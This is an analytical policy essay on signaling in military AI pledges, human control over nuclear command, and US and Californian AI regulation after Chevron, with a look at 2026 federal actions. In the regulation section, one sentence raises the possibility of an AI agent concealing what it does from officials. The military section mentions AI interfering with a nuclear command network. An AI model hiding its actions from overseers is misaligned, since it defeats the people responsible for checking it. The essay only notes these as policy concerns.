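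However, it is weak as a costly signal. It creates no new legal obligations, and much depends on words such as "appropriate". The transparency measure requires only that a state's own defence personnel be able to audit its systems, and Steene and Jenks say explicitly that it does not extend to outsiders. A rival would therefore have trouble detecting a breach, so the expected penalty for cheating is low even if the penalty for a proven breach would be high.

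Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reports 47 later that month, and by 27 November 2024 there were 58, including Britain, Germany, Israel and Ukraine. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were not among them. Their absence is evidence of recklessness only if states that break the pledge face serious consequences. They may simply have disliked an American initiative.

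In April 2023 CNAS warned that the Declaration could "die on the vine" without significant American effort. The endorsers held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but according to Just Security the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. That October the United States voted against a United Nations resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that the resolution could lead to centralised global control of the technology.

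About a third of the countries at the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026, agreed to a declaration. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the United States and China opted out. Both also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024, according to CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

The end of the meetings seems inconsistent with the promise to continue discussions, yet Washington has faced no obvious consequences. Other endorsers may still follow the measures, and a norm can survive after the state that proposed it leaves. But this norm has lost its main sponsor, which also supplies much of the world's AI.

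### Human control over nuclear weapons

Daniels appears to have said little about NC3 specifically. In December 2023 he wrote an op-ed for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine best known for covering nuclear risk. But CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) describes the op-ed as being about the Biden administration's executive order on AI and the importance of clear signals in AI policy, and doesn't mention nuclear command. Elsewhere, he may have come closest to the subject when he cited the RAND wargame in his 2021 article on the OODA loop. The arguments for and against nuclear pledges therefore have to be drawn mainly from other writers.

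The original draft of the Political Declaration included such a pledge. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the draft recommended human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have made the pledge broad, since radar operators and intelligence analysts inform such decisions without making them.

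The statement that President Biden and President Xi made in Lima in November 2024 was narrower. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Two months earlier, China had declined to support the document from the second REAIM summit, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. Since China agreed to the Lima statement, it evidently accepts the principle in some form.

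A pledge not to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is fairly believable even though breaking it carries no set penalty. Few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so most states would gain little by cheating. For the same reason, making the pledge reveals little about which states are cautious. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found launch by algorithm relatively easy to disavow but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it.

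It is harder for states to pledge to keep AI out of early warning and decision support, because it could be useful in both. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, accepts that better warning and tracking might make nuclear war less likely. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could do so.

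Shanahan's main worry is that errors will spread between these systems. For example, one program might mistake a harmless object for a missile, and a second might use that output to assess the enemy's intentions. Officers would then see two alarming reports that seem to confirm each other but come from a single mistake. If the president ordered a launch because of these reports, a human would still have made the decision, as Biden and Xi promised.

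AI may influence nuclear decisions without officials noticing. An analyst might use a language model for a routine assessment that is later used in nuclear planning, so Shanahan wants officials to disclose any generative AI behind the options they prepare. He also judged the models of 2025 too brittle for such work. The best current models may be less brittle, but however accurate they were, a president would not know that a briefing relied on them unless officials disclosed it. AI could also help a state find an enemy's missile submarines. The enemy might then doubt that it could strike back after an attack and feel pressure to fire first, even if humans made every launch decision.

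Later American and Chinese statements have left these gaps open. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts of a summit in September 2026. The Chinese account said that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American account announced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with enforcement or verification. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers far more decisions than the Biden–Xi statement but demands less of the human, since an officer who approves a machine's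 list without reading it is still "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

The incident channel may prove more useful than either formula. American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) described an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A call through a working channel could help settle that question if the government receiving it believed the caller.

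### When power and intentions change

Even a costly signal may stop working if the sender's circumstances change. Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider an extreme case in which the United States alone acquires AI so powerful that it could threaten other states' survival. A rival that saw this coming might attack first. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could prevent this by promising restraint, and they find two problems with using costly signals to do so.

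They call one the power shift problem. A penalty that seems large now may seem trivial to a state that later dominates the world. In the numerical example above, the size of the reckless state's gain did not matter because the state could get it without signing. Here, refusing to give any assurance might provoke an attack before its AI is ready, so the state will sign regardless. To make it keep its word afterwards, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating, whether that gain is 5 or 500.

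Tied hands are unlikely to meet this standard. Foreign governments would have little power left to punish the United States, and American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if their country seemed to benefit. Sunk and installment costs are also unlikely to meet it, since an aggressive state would willingly accept them now to dominate later. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, although the assets would have to be enormous.

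They also consider making aggression impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would need proof that the other side had no secret system without the restriction.

Their other objection, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change when new leaders take office or current ones change their minds. For example, a rival might have judged correctly in 2023 that the Biden administration meant what it said in the Political Declaration, and still have been wrong about American policy two years later.

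Patell and Guest concede that their hardest case may never arise. If rivals doubt that such powerful AI is possible, or that the United States would use it against them, a combination of weaker signals may reassure them enough. The power shift problem is also milder for ordinary military pledges, because no state expects to become too powerful for the others to constrain. The type shift problem still applies in full. Patell and Guest recommend addressing it with regular diplomacy. Each diplomatic statement proves little alone, but repeated contact gives other states more chances to notice a change of intentions. The loss of the Declaration's meetings may therefore matter more to its endorsers than its loose wording, because they no longer have a regular occasion to ask Washington which promises it still intends to keep.

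## Regulating civilian AI in the United States

In the summer of 2024, the United States had no binding federal rules written for AI, and Congress was unlikely to pass any before the November election. Daniels's work on civilian regulation, most of it with colleagues at CSET, therefore focuses on what officials could do under existing laws.

### Three principles

Daniels and Murdick (2024) make the general argument in *Enabling Principles for AI Governance*, which draws on earlier research by CSET, where Dewey Murdick was then executive director. They reject a single rule for all AI because systems develop along different paths and do different kinds of harm. A hiring program trained on skewed data may turn away qualified people for years before anyone notices, while a fault in a self-driving car can kill someone immediately. An inspector would need different evidence and skills to catch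 each problem.

Their first principle is to know what harm AI does. They sort harms into four groups: demonstrated harms; probable harms, from known risks in systems already in use; implied harms, which researchers might yet uncover in those systems; and speculative harms, including human extinction. The list runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest, regardless of severity, so a regulator who worked through it in order would reach the worst possible harms last.

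Much of the evidence would come from incident reports. Companies would have to report some incidents and could choose to report others. The reports would go to an agency with a clear regulatory role and some distance from developers, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Members of the public could complain to the government, a non-profit body or a news outlet. Daniels and Murdick would start with deaths, major property damage and harm to children. If a type of system often failed after updates, regulators could require retesting after each update, much as the Food and Drug Administration keeps evaluating pacemakers. The public system would exclude military and intelligence incidents.

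A rule that requires companies to report their own failures can penalize those that search hardest for them, because they will have the most to report. In the *Fortune* op-ed *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts*, Murdick and Daniels (2024) propose a "phased amnesty" for developers who report themselves. They do not explain the phases or say which failures would be too serious to forgive.

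Incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong. Daniels and Murdick also want research into how to measure AI systems, and "horizon scanning", which means systematically watching for new capabilities at home and abroad. They suggest a monitoring centre that would track openly available work and help intelligence agencies combine it with classified material.

The principle of preparing people is essentially a call for AI literacy. Daniels and Murdick want policymakers to know the main types of model, what each does badly and how AI output can bias the person reading it. They want workers to learn when to trust such output and citizens to be alert to convincing fakes. Few people would object to these goals, but Daniels and Murdick do not say how much policymakers need to know or how anyone would check.

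The remaining principle is adaptability. Officials should use existing law where it fits, write rules they can revise, and avoid tying them to today's methods, since the next advance may need less computing power. Rules should also not entrench large firms. Daniels and Murdick argue that to avoid regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, the government needs a large and expensive staff able to test models itself. Leaving the testing to companies would save money, but the biggest companies may then shape the standards to suit themselves. Daniels and Murdick suggest that a government trying to eliminate a risk should be more willing to pay for independence from industry than one trying only to reduce it.

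Daniels and Murdick also claim that early regulation, even if officials must keep correcting it, builds "muscle memory" for governing more advanced systems. To set up an incident office, for example, officials must decide where it sits, what counts as an incident and who pays. Acting early often means acting on thin evidence. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures may prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while delay may leave society unprepared. If Daniels and Murdick are right, even an ineffective or unnecessary measure has some value as practice.

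They offer no historical case to support this, and the skill lasts only as long as the people and offices that acquired it. President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI, one of their starting points, in January 2025. Practice on familiar harms may also transfer poorly, since checking a lending program for discrimination does not teach an official to tell whether an AI agent is concealing what it does.

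### The end of Chevron deference

A plan that relies on agencies depends on how far judges let them interpret their own powers. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if the judge would have read the law differently. This practice was known as Chevron deference, after a 1984 Supreme Court case.

On 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about fishing boats. As Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* explains, the National Marine Fisheries Service places observers on boats to check that crews obey the law. The statute made some fishermen, including those off Alaska, pay for their observers, but otherwise the agency usually paid. In 2013, short of money, it decided to charge others as well, although the law had not changed. Since the ruling, judges must interpret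 ambiguous laws using their own judgment, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024). In 2022, in a case about power plants, the Court had required "clear congressional authorization" for rules of great consequence, as Brookings' *As technology races forward, the ability to deal with it* recounts.

The end of Chevron deference matters more for AI because Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes without AI in mind, so anyone applying them to a language model has to interpret them. Before the decision, Bullock (2024) noted in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that Justice Elena Kagan had brought up the government's ability to respond to AI when the Court heard the case. Experts quoted in FedScoop's *Chevron's downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence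 laws* thought that much of Biden's order would survive but that Congress would have to write new laws more precisely.

Thirteen days after the *Loper Bright* ruling, Murdick and Daniels accepted that it had weakened agencies, and added judges to their list of people who need AI literacy. They still advised agencies to use existing powers rather than pursue new regulations. Daniels and CSET analyst Jack Corrigan went further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, arguing that existing powers might be "even more practical" after the ruling, because agencies would not spend scarce resources on new processes that companies could challenge. In FedScoop's *AI won't pause for the election, and AI regulation shouldn't either*, they added that regulators using existing rules might face fewer lawsuits.

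That holds where a statute plainly covers the new technology. But the fisheries agency also thought it was using an existing authority, and it lost the deference that had protected its reading of the law. An agency that stretches an old, vague law to cover AI is in a similar position. An agency is safer if Congress has expressly given it discretion, such as discretion to set safety standards, because *Loper Bright* leaves such grants in place. The plan's prospects therefore vary by statute.

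### Aviation as a test case

In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024), Jack Corrigan, Daniels, Lauren Kahn and Danny Hague used the Federal Aviation Administration, which has unusually strong statutes, to demonstrate a method that other agencies could copy. They chose a sector, listed possible uses of AI in it, found the office responsible for each use and read the laws that office works under. They then asked whether those laws cover the use and whether the office's procedures are adequate for it.

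Commercial aircraft need FAA certification to fly legally, and that certification covers whatever technology they contain. The agency can therefore regulate an AI autopilot even if Congress never anticipated one. The FAA also licenses pilots and approves their training for each new type of aircraft, so it can require them to train with the AI. In air traffic control, it may "develop, alter, test, and evaluate systems", which is broad enough to include software that recommends flight paths. Corrigan and colleagues conclude that the agency probably needs no new powers for either use.

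The FAA's procedures are less ready. The agency expects software to produce "repeatable and deterministic results" when checked, and inspectors must be able to trace a system's behaviour to written requirements. A trained model may respond differently in two situations that look identical to the pilot because it has detected a difference the pilot cannot see. The FAA also did not assess the quality of training data during certification. To do so, it would need AI specialists, whom it did not appear to employ, and standardised tests, which did not yet exist.

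The Boeing 737 Max case shows that a regulator can have authority and still not use it well. Boeing changed a flight-control system in a way that made the system harder for pilots to override, and did not give them adequate notice or training. The change played a direct role in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had authority over both the aircraft and the training. Critics have long complained that the agency is too close to the companies it regulates and supervises outside certifiers poorly.

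In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a new independent body that would license companies building high-risk or sophisticated general-purpose models. Corrigan and colleagues reply that such a body would take years to fund and staff. They also think it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry. Both points are persuasive for aircraft, but Corrigan and colleagues optimistically expect other regulators to be in a similar position to the FAA. The FAA can reject an aircraft before anyone boards it, while many agencies can act only after a product has harmed someone. Corrigan and colleagues also concede that some chatbots may not fit under any agency and may require new powers.

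### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, targeted those general-purpose models. Daniels wrote about it that June in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to CSET, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to take measures against critical harms and report incidents. Daniels discussed the difficulty of moving from voluntary to mandatory regulation and the balance between innovation and responsible development. CSET's summary of the article gives the views of both sides but no verdict from Daniels.

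Supporters made a fairly modest case for SB 1047, which the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* describes as asking a "small handful of companies" to take reasonable care against very serious harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) records their argument that the law would formalise existing promises, since most of the developers had already agreed to test their models and plan for safety. The bill would also have attached a penalty to breaking those promises, which voluntary pledges usually lack. The California State Senate listed the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's backers.

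According to the Carnegie Endowment, opponents said the bill rested on alarmist fantasies, would hurt California's competitiveness and neglected nearer problems such as discrimination and disinformation. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that OpenAI argued the federal government should act instead. Another objection was that developers of open models cannot control what others do with them, and might stop publishing them if the law held developers responsible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the "kill switch" among the provisions that some critics misdescribed. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control.

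The computing threshold was a harder problem because better methods can reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount halved each year, to take a hypothetical rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need an eighth of that in three years. The law would no longer cover it, though it would be no less dangerous. Supporters could answer that the most capable new models, whose risks nobody has yet measured, would still exceed the threshold.

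Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of their use. His objection resembles the reasoning behind a sector-based approach, although the bill addressed the models that such an approach covers worst. Newsom then convened a group of experts to design a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's new bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. California had enacted a form of the mandatory reporting that Daniels and Murdick had wanted from the federal government.

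### Paris, Brussels and Chinese open models

SB 1047 had much in common with the European Union's AI Act, including safety testing and outside audits, but it placed its duties mainly on developers rather than deployers, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM. In 2025 Mia Hoffmann and Daniels wrote about the EU's changing role in global AI policy for Tech Policy Press, according to CSET. CSET's *Will the Paris artificial intelligence summit set a unified approach*, a discussion by Hoffmann, Mina Narayanan and Daniels, had appeared that February and considered whether the summit could produce a shared framework. The summit did not produce one. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which China and India signed, according to Simon Fraser University's *The Paris AI Summit* (2025).

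Daniels and Hanna Dohmen's July 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs* examined how open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 were challenging American dominance, according to CSET's *China's Overlooked AI Strategy* (2025). The Atlantic Council's *Daniels publishes article on China's soft power strategy in AI* (2025) adds that the models' low cost makes them a tool of influence in the developing world. In his contribution to the *War on the Rocks* collection *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work* (2025), Daniels explained that open models give governments and companies with little money strong performance with few obstacles, and that if their programmers then build services on Chinese models, Chinese technology becomes part of the country's infrastructure.

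Others have since found similar patterns. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models and that Baidu, once committed to closed models, has begun to release some openly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that cheap open models also help Chinese companies use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, which strengthens the country's manufacturing.

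It is less certain how much power this gives Beijing. A user who has downloaded a model can keep running it even if relations with China worsen, so China cannot threaten to withdraw it. Its influence must come from subtler things, such as the political slant of a model's answers, programmers' habits and users' desire for the next version. Closed American models give Washington more direct leverage, so foreign governments may hesitate to depend on them.

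In March 2026 Daniels and Dohmen recommended stronger support for open models in the United States, a "recalibration" of export controls, and incentives for companies to adopt permissive licences. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had already called for open models, so on this point they were urging the government to go further with its existing policy. The advice is consistent with the 2024 *Fortune* op-ed, in which Murdick and Daniels warned that restrictions on chip exports might slow China only temporarily.

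### Federal policy in 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

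In form, this follows some of the advice that Daniels and his colleagues had given. Officials used an existing authority and acted within days, while Congress might have taken years. Early access also lets the government examine new capabilities before the public can use them, which serves the purpose of horizon scanning. But Corrigan and colleagues favoured existing agencies largely because those agencies know particular industries. Export controls are meant to govern what foreigners may obtain, and are a crude way to decide whether a general-purpose model is safe to sell.

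The public also learned little from the episode. Daniels and Murdick wanted incident data partly so that legislators and citizens could see which harms were common and use that knowledge to shape the law. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was refusing in November to release information about the framework. Officials may be gaining experience of their own, but nobody outside the government can tell whether they are learning the right lessons.

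This arrangement lacks the flexibility that Daniels and Murdick intended, in which officials can revise a rule when the evidence changes but companies know what it requires in the meantime. An aircraft maker cannot be sure that its next autopilot will pass, but it knows which office will judge it and by what procedure. An AI developer in June 2026 had to go by an order that called early access voluntary and the example of a competitor whose models had just disappeared from the market. The courts offer limited help, because the export-control statute exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. *Loper Bright* has therefore restrained this power much less than it has restrained the ordinary regulators on whom Daniels and his colleagues rely.

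Such uncertainty probably favours large firms, which can afford lawyers and regular contact with officials. It also affects the contest with China. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said the withdrawal had shown the world that America could "yank access to AI technology", and that many countries were looking at open models as a result. Ng was describing a mood rather than measured purchases, though the worry is understandable. CEPA's *Why China's Open Source Message Wins* likewise lists Washington's power to change the terms of access as a drawback of American AI for foreign buyers.

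The American open models that Daniels and Dohmen recommend would ease that worry, but the government cannot use an export order to recall a model once people abroad have downloaded it. It would have to find any serious danger before release, perhaps within the 30 days of early access. Developers would have even more reason to know in advance which tests a model must pass and who can stop its publication. Officials could publish those criteria and still revise them whenever a new model exposed a gap.
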